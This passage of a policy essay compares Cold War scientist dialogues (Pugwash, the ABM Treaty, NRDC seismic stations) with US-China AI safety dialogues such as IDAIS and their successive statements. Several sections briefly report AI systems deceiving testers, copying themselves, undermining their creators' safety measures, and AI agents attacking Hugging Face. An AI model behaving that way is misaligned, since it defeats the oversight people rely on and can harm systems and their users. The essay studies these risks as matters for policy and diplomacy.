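The group ended with a list of 11 questions for further study, such as how to limit anti-ballistic missiles, what unit to count, and how much each side could check without inspectors. The governments took longer to begin arms talks. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders delayed the talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. Warsaw Pact troops then invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, on the eve of an announcement of formal talks.

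Official negotiations opened in November 1969. Nazarkin (2021) recounts that the two governments took a year and a half to agree to focus on a permanent treaty on missile defences and some restrictions on offensive weapons. They signed both agreements in May 1972. The agreements combined the American idea of limiting defences with the Soviet demand to limit offence at the same time. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

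### Who deserves the credit

Adler gives the American experts much of the credit. In his account, the US government adopted their ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union and led to the ABM Treaty. HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, credits Pugwash and Doty's group with a radical change in the Soviet leadership's position. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for influence on the Soviet side in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. As Rani summarises it, he shows that Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to the leaders who made the decision, and opportunities to speak to them at the right moments.

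One of several simpler explanations is that the Soviet defences didn't work, so the Soviet government lost very little by giving them up. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff wrote in May 1966 that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm the system around Moscow. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system's designers had planned for only six or seven incoming missiles.

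Another explanation for arms control is that the two countries had reached rough parity in missiles. In December 1967 Doty told the Soviet participants that American missile numbers had levelled off while theirs were growing fast. A freeze then would have left the Soviet Union behind, but a few years later it would have confirmed rough equality. Parity explains the timing better than the scientists' argument does, because they had been making it since 1964. But parity doesn't explain why the two countries singled out missile defences.

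Leaders also had their own reasons for wanting the treaty. Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some success in arms control. American officials hoped the treaty would check the Soviet build-up, according to the National Security Archive. Henry Kissinger, by then national security adviser, defended it to Congress with the same argument the scientists had made, that it would reduce the pressure for an offensive arms race. He had met with them in Moscow in 1967 as a Harvard professor, but he could have heard the argument from many people in Washington.

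Soviet leaders could also have heard the idea through official channels from the start. Nazarkin recounts that William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, presented it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in January 1964, with cost estimates. Rani answers that Soviet scientists trusted American colleagues they knew far more than Soviet leaders trusted American officials, which is plausible but hard to prove.

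Adler answered such explanations differently. The reading notes *Adler, Emergence of Cooperation* (2008) quote him saying that his approach explains why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control. This is a good point. Through the early 1960s the official slogan was general and complete disarmament, which Doty told the Moscow meeting had been no use in dealing with the arms race. A Soviet leader who learned that his defences were useless could have quietly stopped paying for them. But to sign a treaty that kept both countries open to attack, he needed a theory of why that was desirable, which American strategists had supplied.

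Rani judged two accounts of the Soviet decision about equally likely. In one, every technical adviser had given up on missile defences, and the leaders would have agreed to limit them anyway. In the other, some advisers were still optimistic, and the scientists' warnings were decisive. Rani still counted the case as a big win for track two. But these near-even odds come from a careful sympathiser judging the most famous case, which researchers chose because it looked like a success. Paul Rubinson was more confident. His 2019 literature review found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in this treaty and in the partial test ban of 1963, according to a summary on the EA Forum. The historian Alison Kraft (2018) was more cautious, writing that scholars know remarkably little about the impact of such groups.

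Soviet documents could separate the explanations, if historians could see enough of them.

| Explanation | What the documents should contain if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists persuaded the leaders | A leader using the argument about first strikes before American negotiators did, and crediting a scientist | Many contacts, but very little evidence of direct appeals |
| Defences didn't work | Failed tests or budget reviews just before the decision | Clear on the Moscow system; unclear on whether leaders still hoped for a better one |
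| Parity | Refusal of any freeze until missile numbers were close | The timing fits |
| Leaders wanted an agreement | Orders to find a success in arms control, with little interest in which weapon | Strong for Brezhnev and Kosygin |

Participants' memories can fill some of the gaps, though they tend to favour the participants. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists recalled, in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, that American physicists had helped to convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and counterproductive (Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). The letter is valuable because it comes from the Soviet side. But the committee was asking whether the Americans had changed their minds now that President Ronald Reagan wanted a defence in space, so it had a reason to remind them of their earlier success.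 The letter also describes what physicists believed, not what Brezhnev believed.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The second case requires less guesswork about private conversations because the scientists installed equipment. Two treaties from the 1970s limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the treaties but had not ratified them, and from 1982 to 1990 the two governments renegotiated how to verify them, as van der Vink and Paine describe.

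Much of the dispute was over the formula seismologists use to estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its magnitude: m = a + b log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the rock. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who uses the Nevada constants will therefore overestimate Soviet yields. If b is 0.75 and her value for a is too low by 0.3, she will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 375.

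On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and to improve estimates of yields. The Los Angeles Times (1986) called the Soviet approval unprecedented. By mid-July the Americans had about a dozen seismic devices in the hills of Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) described this as the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

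The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests the year before, so the stations had no Soviet tests to record in their first months. Fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the site in September 1987. They wanted to learn how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves, which fade over long distances, travelled through the local rock. Analysts needed this sort of information to correct the formula. Stations inside the Soviet Union later became one of the main reasons American estimates of Soviet yields improved.

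Three stations around one test site were no substitute for a wider network. On 1 August 1986 the ground shook near Novaya Zemlya, a different Soviet test site, in a region with few earthquakes. Smith explained in *Geosciences* that regional data couldn't show whether the Soviet Union had broken its own moratorium. Data from distant stations eventually showed that it was an earthquake.

The project settled one part of the official dispute by showing that Moscow would admit foreign instruments, which sceptics had doubted. But better data could not persuade some critics, who didn't want verification to improve. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, then presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic methods, in order to keep testing. The governments agreed on new verification procedures in 1990, after joint official experiments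 at both test sites in 1988, but it is hard to say how much the private stations contributed to that agreement. The complete ban that the NRDC wanted came only in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

Access to the Soviet leadership is easier to show here than in the 1960s. In July 1986 the Soviet partner, Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the academy, and the NRDC's Thomas Cochran spoke to reporters straight after a meeting attended by Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*). The physicist Richard Garwin, who knew Velikhov from unofficial talks, recalled that Velikhov had taken part in a Central Committee review of a Soviet plan for missile interceptors in orbit around 1980. The reviewers rejected the plan as too costly and vulnerable. Velikhov then founded the scientists' committee that wrote to the Americans. Von Hippel's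 *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts that when Reagan proposed a space defence, the committee's studies recommended cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy.

The scientists themselves argued from cost, so it is hard to treat cost and persuasion as rival explanations in the 1980s. Gorbachev's choices are also hard to attribute to a single cause. He wanted Washington to join his moratorium, and the NRDC gave him a way to embarrass the American officials who said nobody could verify one. Evangelista's opponents think the activists had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) called the claim for Reagan's hard line "conservative mythology", although he had helped lead the physicians' movement that Evangelista praises. A hard line from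 Washington might explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but not why he let a private American group set up instruments beside a secret test site.

### A day on Vietnam

The Moscow meeting of December 1967 also included a clear failure. On the second day the same people turned to the Vietnam War. Soviet participants asked why the United States was bombing the north and when it would leave. Kissinger answered that the president felt more pressure from Americans who wanted to win than from those who wanted to stop. He suggested that a trusted third party, such as the Soviet Union, could arrange talks in a way that let both sides save face. Millionshchikov replied that no intermediary could succeed until the United States showed the will to end the war. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist, compared the American position to Napoleon's in Moscow. The argument continued into the third morning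 without result.

Millionshchikov also wanted the American scientists to publicise the programme of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. According to Rani, the Soviet government had already seen the conferences as a propaganda tool in the early years of Pugwash and had tried, with mixed success, to dictate what its delegation did.

The comparison is useful because the same scientists discussed missile defences and Vietnam in the same room during the same week. They understood missile defence technology better than their leaders did, and could argue about radars and numbers of launchers. They had no special knowledge of Vietnam, and each side mostly defended its government or apologised for it.

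Discussion of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons went somewhat better. The participants disagreed about who should inspect West Germany's reactors, but at lunch the historian Vladimir Khvostov told Kissinger that he expected the Soviet side to be flexible. Two days later a Soviet chemist, Aleksandr Vinogradov, complained that no Pugwash proposal had ever become policy, and gave this treaty as an example. The two governments signed it six months later, in July. Khvostov's hint didn't cause that, but it was the kind of early signal officials like to have. Vinogradov's complaint was premature, which is a reason not to judge a dialogue by its results at any one meeting.

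### What these cases needed, and what AI lacks

In both cases some participants had access to their country's leaders, and those leaders already had a reason to want an agreement, but neither condition lasts. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American-Russian nuclear programmes in the 1990s that a network of scientists had supported, notes that many of the programmes eventually faltered. An AI dialogue can meet both conditions for a while if some participants have access to leaders like Velikhov's and a summit is coming.

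Some of the weapons the scientists discussed could also be counted from a distance. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, explained in Moscow that missile submarines were large enough for the other side to count during construction. Mobile missiles worried him because nobody could be sure how many there were. AI models are much more like the mobile missiles. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show what the models inside can do, and anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run it somewhere else.

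The slow pace of weapons development also helped the negotiators. Wiesner's discussion paper covered the next five years because a new weapon system took at least that long to build and install. The eight years from Ruina's proposal to the treaty spanned one or two generations of missiles. At the recent pace of AI development, eight years would span so many generations of models that the systems described in the first drafts would no longer be in use.

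Some of the comparison fits AI well. Rathjens told the Soviet participants that when Americans didn't know the purpose of a Soviet system, they would assume the worst and overreact. AI developers who can't see how carefully a rival tests its models have the same problem. The quarrel over chips also has a precedent. At the 1967 meeting, Artsimovich spoke passionately about Soviet scientists' need for American computers. Wiesner said he had favoured a freer policy, but that advanced computers were essential to a missile defence, so selling them carried a military risk. The treaty followed less than five years later, so a dispute over computer exports doesn't have to prevent an agreement on safety. But missile defences had no civilian use, which made the treaty easier to reach. Both governments in today's chip dispute expect AI to make their countries richer, so they would give up far more by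 limiting it.

The greatest difference from the Cold War is that private companies build the most capable AI systems. Companies built American missiles too, but the US government was the only customer, and it stopped ordering them when it signed a treaty. AI companies raise their own money, sell to the public and decide what to train. A president who agreed to a limit with China would still need the legal power to impose it on the companies, which would have the money and motive to resist.

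This also changes who can take part. Wiesner and Ruina could advise their government against missile defences without hurting an employer, because they were university professors who had learned about the technology in government service. The people who know most about frontier AI now work for the companies that sell it. In a modern version of the seismic project, Chinese and American testers might run an agreed set of safety tests on each other's models. The NRDC needed permission from governments, and these testers would also need it from every company whose model they tested. A company could refuse for commercial reasons that diplomats could do little about. It could also agree to a modest exchange while the two governments were still arguing about the agenda, which no missile contractor could have done.

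## Whether American and Chinese participants come to see the same dangers

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the main American-Chinese channel devoted to frontier AI, signed their first joint statement in October 2023, and Chinese and Western participants have signed another at each of the four meetings since. The statements are good evidence that some prominent people in both countries fear the same things, but weak evidence that the meetings caused this or that many other people agree. The first signatories seem to have agreed before they met, which makes it hard to tell whether the dialogues changed anyone's mind. Historians can look for such changes more easily among the Soviet and American scientists who discussed missile defences, because they disagreed when they first raised the subject in 1964.

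### Five meetings

Four scientists started the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell in Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs them, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. That removes one common reason to distrust a dialogue's agenda. But the forum's staff also sign the statements, so not every signatory is an independent scientist.

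The table's numbers come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Another version of the lists adds one or two names to each of the first three. The last column shows which of the three levels of shared threat perception (existence, urgency and mutual need) the signatories reached.

| Meeting | Signatories (from China) | Main dangers | What they agreed on |
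|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 (4) | Misuse; escape from human control | The dangers exist |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 (13) | AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power or deceives; weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks | The dangers exist, with specific behaviours listed |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 (11) | Loss of control; malicious use | The dangers exist and countries need each other, but urgency stays open |
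| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 (15) | Deception; loss of control | The dangers exist, and current systems already show early signs |
| London, April 2026 | The four founders and others | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Cyberattacks are urgent, and countries partly need each other to stop them |

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Their statement appeared with *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre. The signatories worried that terrorists might soon use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and that later systems might escape human control. They wanted developers to register advanced models, let outsiders audit them and shut down unsafe systems immediately, according to a summary of IDAIS (2023). Each government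 could require all of this at home. The signatories also wanted governments to coordinate, but said little about what one country needed from another.

In Beijing, the participants added a list of red lines but set no timetable for them. They wanted to prohibit AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The list is more useful than a general warning because engineers can test for most of the behaviors on it. For example, they can put a model in a sealed environment and see whether it copies itself to another machine. Power-seeking is harder to test for. An agent that requests more computing time to finish a job is acquiring resources, and careful engineers could disagree about whether that counts as seeking power.

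The Beijing signatories claimed that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, a claim some historians of Pugwash would make less confidently. More than half of the signatories came from China, including several company executives. Only about four worked at American institutions, and most of the other Westerners were based in Canada or Britain, so the agreement was more between Chinese and Western experts than between Chinese and American ones.

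In Venice, IDAIS went furthest in asking countries to depend on each other. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for national authorities to draw up a global contingency plan for severe AI incidents, and for research into methods that would let one state check another's claims about its AI, including declarations of large training runs. No country can verify such claims alone. The statement urged states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

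The signatories were much vaguer about urgency. They wrote that AI systems that match or surpass human intelligence were likely "in the coming decades", and that many experts thought such systems were imminent. They said states should prepare "regardless of their development timescale". People who expected these systems in two years could sign this alongside people who expected them in 20. This wording was a sensible way to get signatures, but a government that thinks it has 20 years will probably not hurry to set up the international body the signatories wanted.

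The Venice signatories also proposed that developers submit a "safety case" before releasing a model above a certain level of capability. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a design is safe, and engineers in other dangerous industries already make them. The statement exists in two versions. In the one printed in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, research funds for safety and verification would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending. In the archived copy the target is "a significant fraction", which a government could claim to have met with almost any sum. The organisers promoted the meeting with the phrase "global public good", which the Oxford signatories had already used.

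At the Shanghai meeting, the signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' safety measures, and gave examples. In Haas's terms, the two sides had begun to accept the same tests of evidence, which goes further than agreeing that something bad might happen. The signatories wanted developers to evaluate and monitor models before and after release, and wanted research into systems that are safe by design. They also returned to the red lines, this time asking for them to be verifiable and for an international body to coordinate the standards.

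Signatories who accept the same experimental result can still disagree about how urgent the danger is. A model may deceive its testers in a scenario designed to elicit deception, but do so very rarely in ordinary use. One signatory could see the deception as a reason to delay the next model, while another could see it as a fault that engineers will fix in time.

### A deadline in London

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the founders signed again. This time the group gave a timeframe, predicting that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

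The remedies were also more specific. They included:

- capability thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release, set by a legal compact as well as voluntary promises;
- early access to powerful models for people who defend computer systems;
- shared warnings of AI-enabled cyber threats, with arrangements between the leading AI countries;
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

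The signatories thought delay was particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Chinese developers often release their models this way, so the Chinese scientists were endorsing a precaution that could inconvenience companies at home. Their signatures are therefore somewhat more informative than a signature against terrorism.

They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, and recalled that the Chernobyl disaster had damaged the nuclear industry worldwide. This is a good argument that the two countries need each other, since a Chinese AI disaster could turn the public against American AI companies, and vice versa. However, most of the proposed measures were domestic, such as each leading country building its own capacity to test models.

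The official Chinese translation contains a stronger commitment to cooperation than the English version. In English, the signatories recommend that states "commit to prevention efforts". The translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has states commit to working together on prevention.

The versions also define "non-state actors" differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for an intelligence service would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one. The English version puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese version at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.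 These differences are probably slips by translators or editors working quickly. But the difference in definitions would matter a great deal if officials ever used them to decide which attacks to report to each other.

The London statement mentioned loss of control only near the end, saying that cyberattacks should serve as a warning of this and other later risks. The participants probably still worried about it. Eleven days after the meeting, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had both signed earlier IDAIS statements, spoke at a Capitol Hill event on existential risk from AI, according to Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The group may have focused on cyberattacks because governments were more likely to act on them.

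### Agreeing on what to study

Researchers can agree on what to study without agreeing on how dangerous it is. During the Cold War, seismologists needed to know how waves travelled through the rock in Kazakhstan, whether they trusted the Soviet Union or suspected it of cheating on nuclear test limits. The Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities, brings experts together on a similar basis. Its first edition came out of a 2025 conference in Singapore, and the second followed a meeting in May 2026.

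Both editions of the Singapore Consensus divide AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after they are built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has separate sections on assessing the risk of loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations. It also groups its priorities by policy area, which should make them easier for officials to use. Its contributors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute.

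The consensus is weaker evidence of shared fear than the IDAIS statements, because an engineer who thinks loss of control is unrealistic could still endorse research into measuring it, if only to show that the concern is unfounded. But the consensus may do more to produce agreement later. If Chinese and American researchers choose a test together and a model fails it, neither side can easily dismiss the result as foreign propaganda.

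### What the two countries told readers at home

People who attend dialogues have a reason to look for common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided part of that problem by studying documents written mainly for domestic readers and excluding international declarations, in which diplomats choose words that both sides can accept.

The 44 documents, collected in April 2024, included laws, standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers who read both languages went through each document line by line, labelling passages by the risk discussed and the response proposed. They then graded the overlap between the countries. "Strong" meant both sides consistently agreed, "moderate" meant they partly agreed but with notable differences, and "weak" meant they understood or emphasised the subject in fundamentally different ways.

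They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Transparency toward users was one of the areas of strong overlap. An American framework treats transparency as a basis for holding people accountable for AI systems, and a Chinese standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. System reliability was another shared concern.

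This overlap is useful evidence that the two countries recognise many of the same problems. It is much weaker evidence of how urgent they consider those problems, because a ministry can mention a danger in a white paper and spend almost nothing on it. It also doesn't show that either country thinks it needs the other. Any company that sells a product worries about transparency and reliability too, so overlap on those subjects doesn't necessarily extend to loss of control.

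The method also has weaknesses. Two authors graded each overlap independently and settled their disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't formally measure how consistently different people labelled the documents. The sample had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, though roughly equal numbers of passages from each. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so he was probably hoping to find common ground.

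The bigger problem is the study's age. Much of the American position came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration had rescinded by the time the study appeared. The study acknowledges this and points to some continuity, such as American work on technical standards. Still, its grades describe the spring of 2024, before the events that seem to have alarmed both governments most.

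### Chinese officials' fears in 2026

Chinese officials were talking about loss of control before IDAIS existed. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His remark is one of several in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI chose encouraging statements, and a speech at the UN is also weak evidence of what ministries in Beijing spend their time on.

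Those ministries seem to have had more immediate concerns. AFP reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers had until then concentrated on risks such as deepfakes and harm to children (*AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told the agency that Beijing sees AI as very useful and manageable through regulation, more like electricity or the car than a "god-in-a-box". Tse had signed the Shanghai statement on loss of control, so he had no obvious reason to understate his government's interest in it.

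The Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, made its first public statement on AI the same month. Its minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces were using deepfakes and armies of automated trolls to spread political rumours. He called this a threat to China's political and ideological security, according to a Financial Times report retold in Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*. The ministry also mentioned cyber defence, sensitive data and the armed forces, but didn't warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down.

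Concordia AI gave a different impression on 10 September, when it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. Both accounts can be true, because a spy agency and a technology regulator have different jobs. Flagging a risk also commits a regulator to little, and most of its staff can continue to police content.

People can also become more worried about AI without coming to share the fears of IDAIS signatories. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* reports that Wang Wei, the chief operating officer of the social network Weibo, told a seminar in Beijing in July 2026 that people used to associate AI risk mostly with inaccurate or biased content. He now worried about users' judgment, social trust and the order of public opinion. All of these worries still concern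 what people read and believe. An American who heard only that Chinese executives had become more worried about AI could easily assume they meant loss of control.

The two countries' fears overlap most on cyberattacks. A small group of California programmers said they had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that much of China relies on every day. Kevin Xu, an American technology investor, told AFP that the cybersecurity effects of AI agents acting without human oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. This concern is close to loss of control, though a security official may care more about the damage than about whether a human or a machine chose the target.

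The two sides also worry about each other's precautions. Anthropic put tracking code in Claude Code, its programming tool, to catch people copying its models illegally. After the company acknowledged this, China's national vulnerability database warned of a backdoor in the tool. One Chinese security expert at the seminar called the code blatant targeting of China. Chinese officials saw a threat to their networks in what Anthropic considered a defence against theft, so the two sides could begin a dialogue about "AI security" disagreeing over whether the same software is a danger.

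The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had raised AI safety with American officials and companies in the weeks before the September summit. They also warned Washington not to ban Chinese open-source models, in effect admitting that China needs access for its products from the United States. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that the two powers were developing a "more realistic and shared understanding" of the risks, but that China feared the United States might use security as a tool to restrict Chinese technology. So even some people who think the two countries increasingly agree about the danger doubt that they trust each other enough to deal with it together.

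### American officials and the change of government

American officials' fears have changed with elections. By signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, the Biden administration and China both acknowledged that misuse or loss of control of AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the Trump administration avoided the word. In September 2026 it proposed a system for AI incident alerts to China. IDAIS met throughout this period, and its Western participants kept saying much the same things, so it's hard to credit them with either change.

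The gap between governments and everyone else is wider. Six months of consultations before one of the international AI meetings in the summer of 2026 drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The American representative at the meeting emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Chinese and American scientists may therefore find it easier to agree with each other than with officials at home.

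### Old allies and possible converts

Much of the agreement at IDAIS predates the meetings. A week before the Oxford statement, Yao and Dawn Song of Berkeley signed a letter asking governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use (Mukherjee 2023, *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*). Both then signed the Oxford statement. Gardels's version of the Venice statement, a year later, included the same share. The participants may have discussed it at length in Venice, but some of them already supported it before they arrived.

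Newcomers to the dialogues often already shared the regular participants' concerns about AI. Gao Qiqi, a Chinese professor of international relations, first signed an IDAIS statement in Shanghai. He had earlier written a paper on extreme AI risks with several regular participants, including Russell, Xue and Zhang (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*). Tse was already running an AI safety organisation when he signed.

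The lists of signatories show new people joining, mainly in China. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. Eight of the 15 Chinese signatories were new, compared with three of the other 17. Two of the Chinese newcomers worked at CAICT, so the group was gaining people closer to the state. Some of the new signatories may have changed their minds about AI, while others may have held the same views for years and only then been invited or permitted to sign.

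Nobody seems to have measured participants' beliefs before and after a meeting. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists building a shared understanding of the risks as one purpose of the first event, but the organisers didn't publish any measure of what each person thought at the start. The best evidence of change is in the statements, which moved from general warnings to red lines, then to experimental evidence, and finally to a deadline. The participants clearly learned to agree in more detail, which is valuable but a smaller achievement than persuading a sceptic.

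More capable models can explain much of that progression. Cyberattack was one item on the Beijing list in March 2024. By April 2026, the London signatories could point to systems that had found and exploited weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and they put cyberattacks first. The Shanghai signatories could cite evidence of deception because researchers had newer models to test. Even people who had never met would probably have become more worried over those two years.

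The incidents of 2026 are the most plausible reason officials changed their emphasis. Within about two months of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, both the Chinese spy agency and the regulator had drawn attention to dangers from AI. Tse said AI had moved up Beijing's list of priorities because of recent jumps in capability, incidents that served as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development. He didn't mention the dialogues, although he had taken part in one.

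That doesn't rule out a role for them, since Haas expected experts to gain influence after a shock. If Chinese officials had turned to IDAIS participants that summer, their later warnings should contain some of the group's particular concerns, such as models that deceive their testers or copy themselves. Chen's warning about trolls and political rumours doesn't much resemble the IDAIS statements. The regulator's mention of loss of control and biology is closer, but those ideas also circulate through research papers, American companies and Chinese organisations such as Concordia AI.

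Two fairly inexpensive studies would help. Repeating the comparison by Siddiqui and his co-authors with documents from 2026 would show whether the countries' official and corporate concerns have moved closer since the spring of 2024, but not why. To investigate the cause, the organisers could privately ask everyone they invite to the next meeting, including those who don't come, how likely and how soon they think each danger is, and ask again a few months later. If the views of people who attended moved closer together and the others' didn't, the meeting would be part of the reason. If both groups' views moved by the same amount, the cause would more likely be the AI models or the news.

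## Whether ideas from the talks reach the two governments

People who develop a shared fear at an unofficial meeting can't act on it for their governments, so much depends on what officials do with their ideas. Participants worry about this. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast episode from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the center's Xiao Qian and three Chinese participants, one from Alibaba's research institute, discussed whether track two was "merely talking".

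Most people who credit the dialogues with influence have taken part in one. Better evidence comes from officials who received or used the ideas, and from documents written before the decisions they may have influenced.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general from the military-AI dialogue, made the boldest claim for the talks' influence, telling KPBS that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

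The best written evidence for him comes from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019. The two teams met regularly in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. They wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in national security and whether both could accept common limits.

In April 2024 Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl described the results in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl wrote this seven months before the leaders' statement, so they weren't claiming credit with hindsight.

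The teams were also working on a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, they discussed its first six entries, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than write joint ones, which would have been vague enough to suit everyone. An official could use the comparison to prepare for talks without accepting new wording.

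Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, gave a different account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. He recalled that the Biden administration pushed hard to get AI safety onto the agenda for the leaders' meetings. Beijing was unhappy about export controls and at first gave the Americans "the cold shoulder". Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also discussed the subject with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. Gewirtz thought the Chinese side eventually agreed because the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and because talking about AI had little downside. He didn't mention unofficial dialogues, but he was explaining how AI safety reached the leaders' agenda, not how the nuclear statement was negotiated.

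Officials had opportunities to work on that statement themselves. Kimmel mentions in passing that the two governments launched a working group in 2024 on nuclear command and control, the systems leaders use to order a nuclear strike.

The idea may even have moved from the American government into the dialogue. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy at the time. Washington therefore didn't need to learn the principle from track two talks. It is less clear why Beijing agreed. Unofficial talks could have reassured Chinese officials that the Americans wouldn't use the principle as an excuse to pry into Chinese command systems, but no Chinese briefing paper or official's recollection has surfaced to show that they did.

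KPBS also paraphrased Shanahan as making a milder claim, that informal discussions "helped tee up" the agreement. The dates fit that claim. To show that the agreement was "only possible" because of track two, he would need evidence that officials couldn't have reached it themselves, and neither government had to give up anything it obviously wanted in order to accept the principle.

### Sounding out Beijing on military talks

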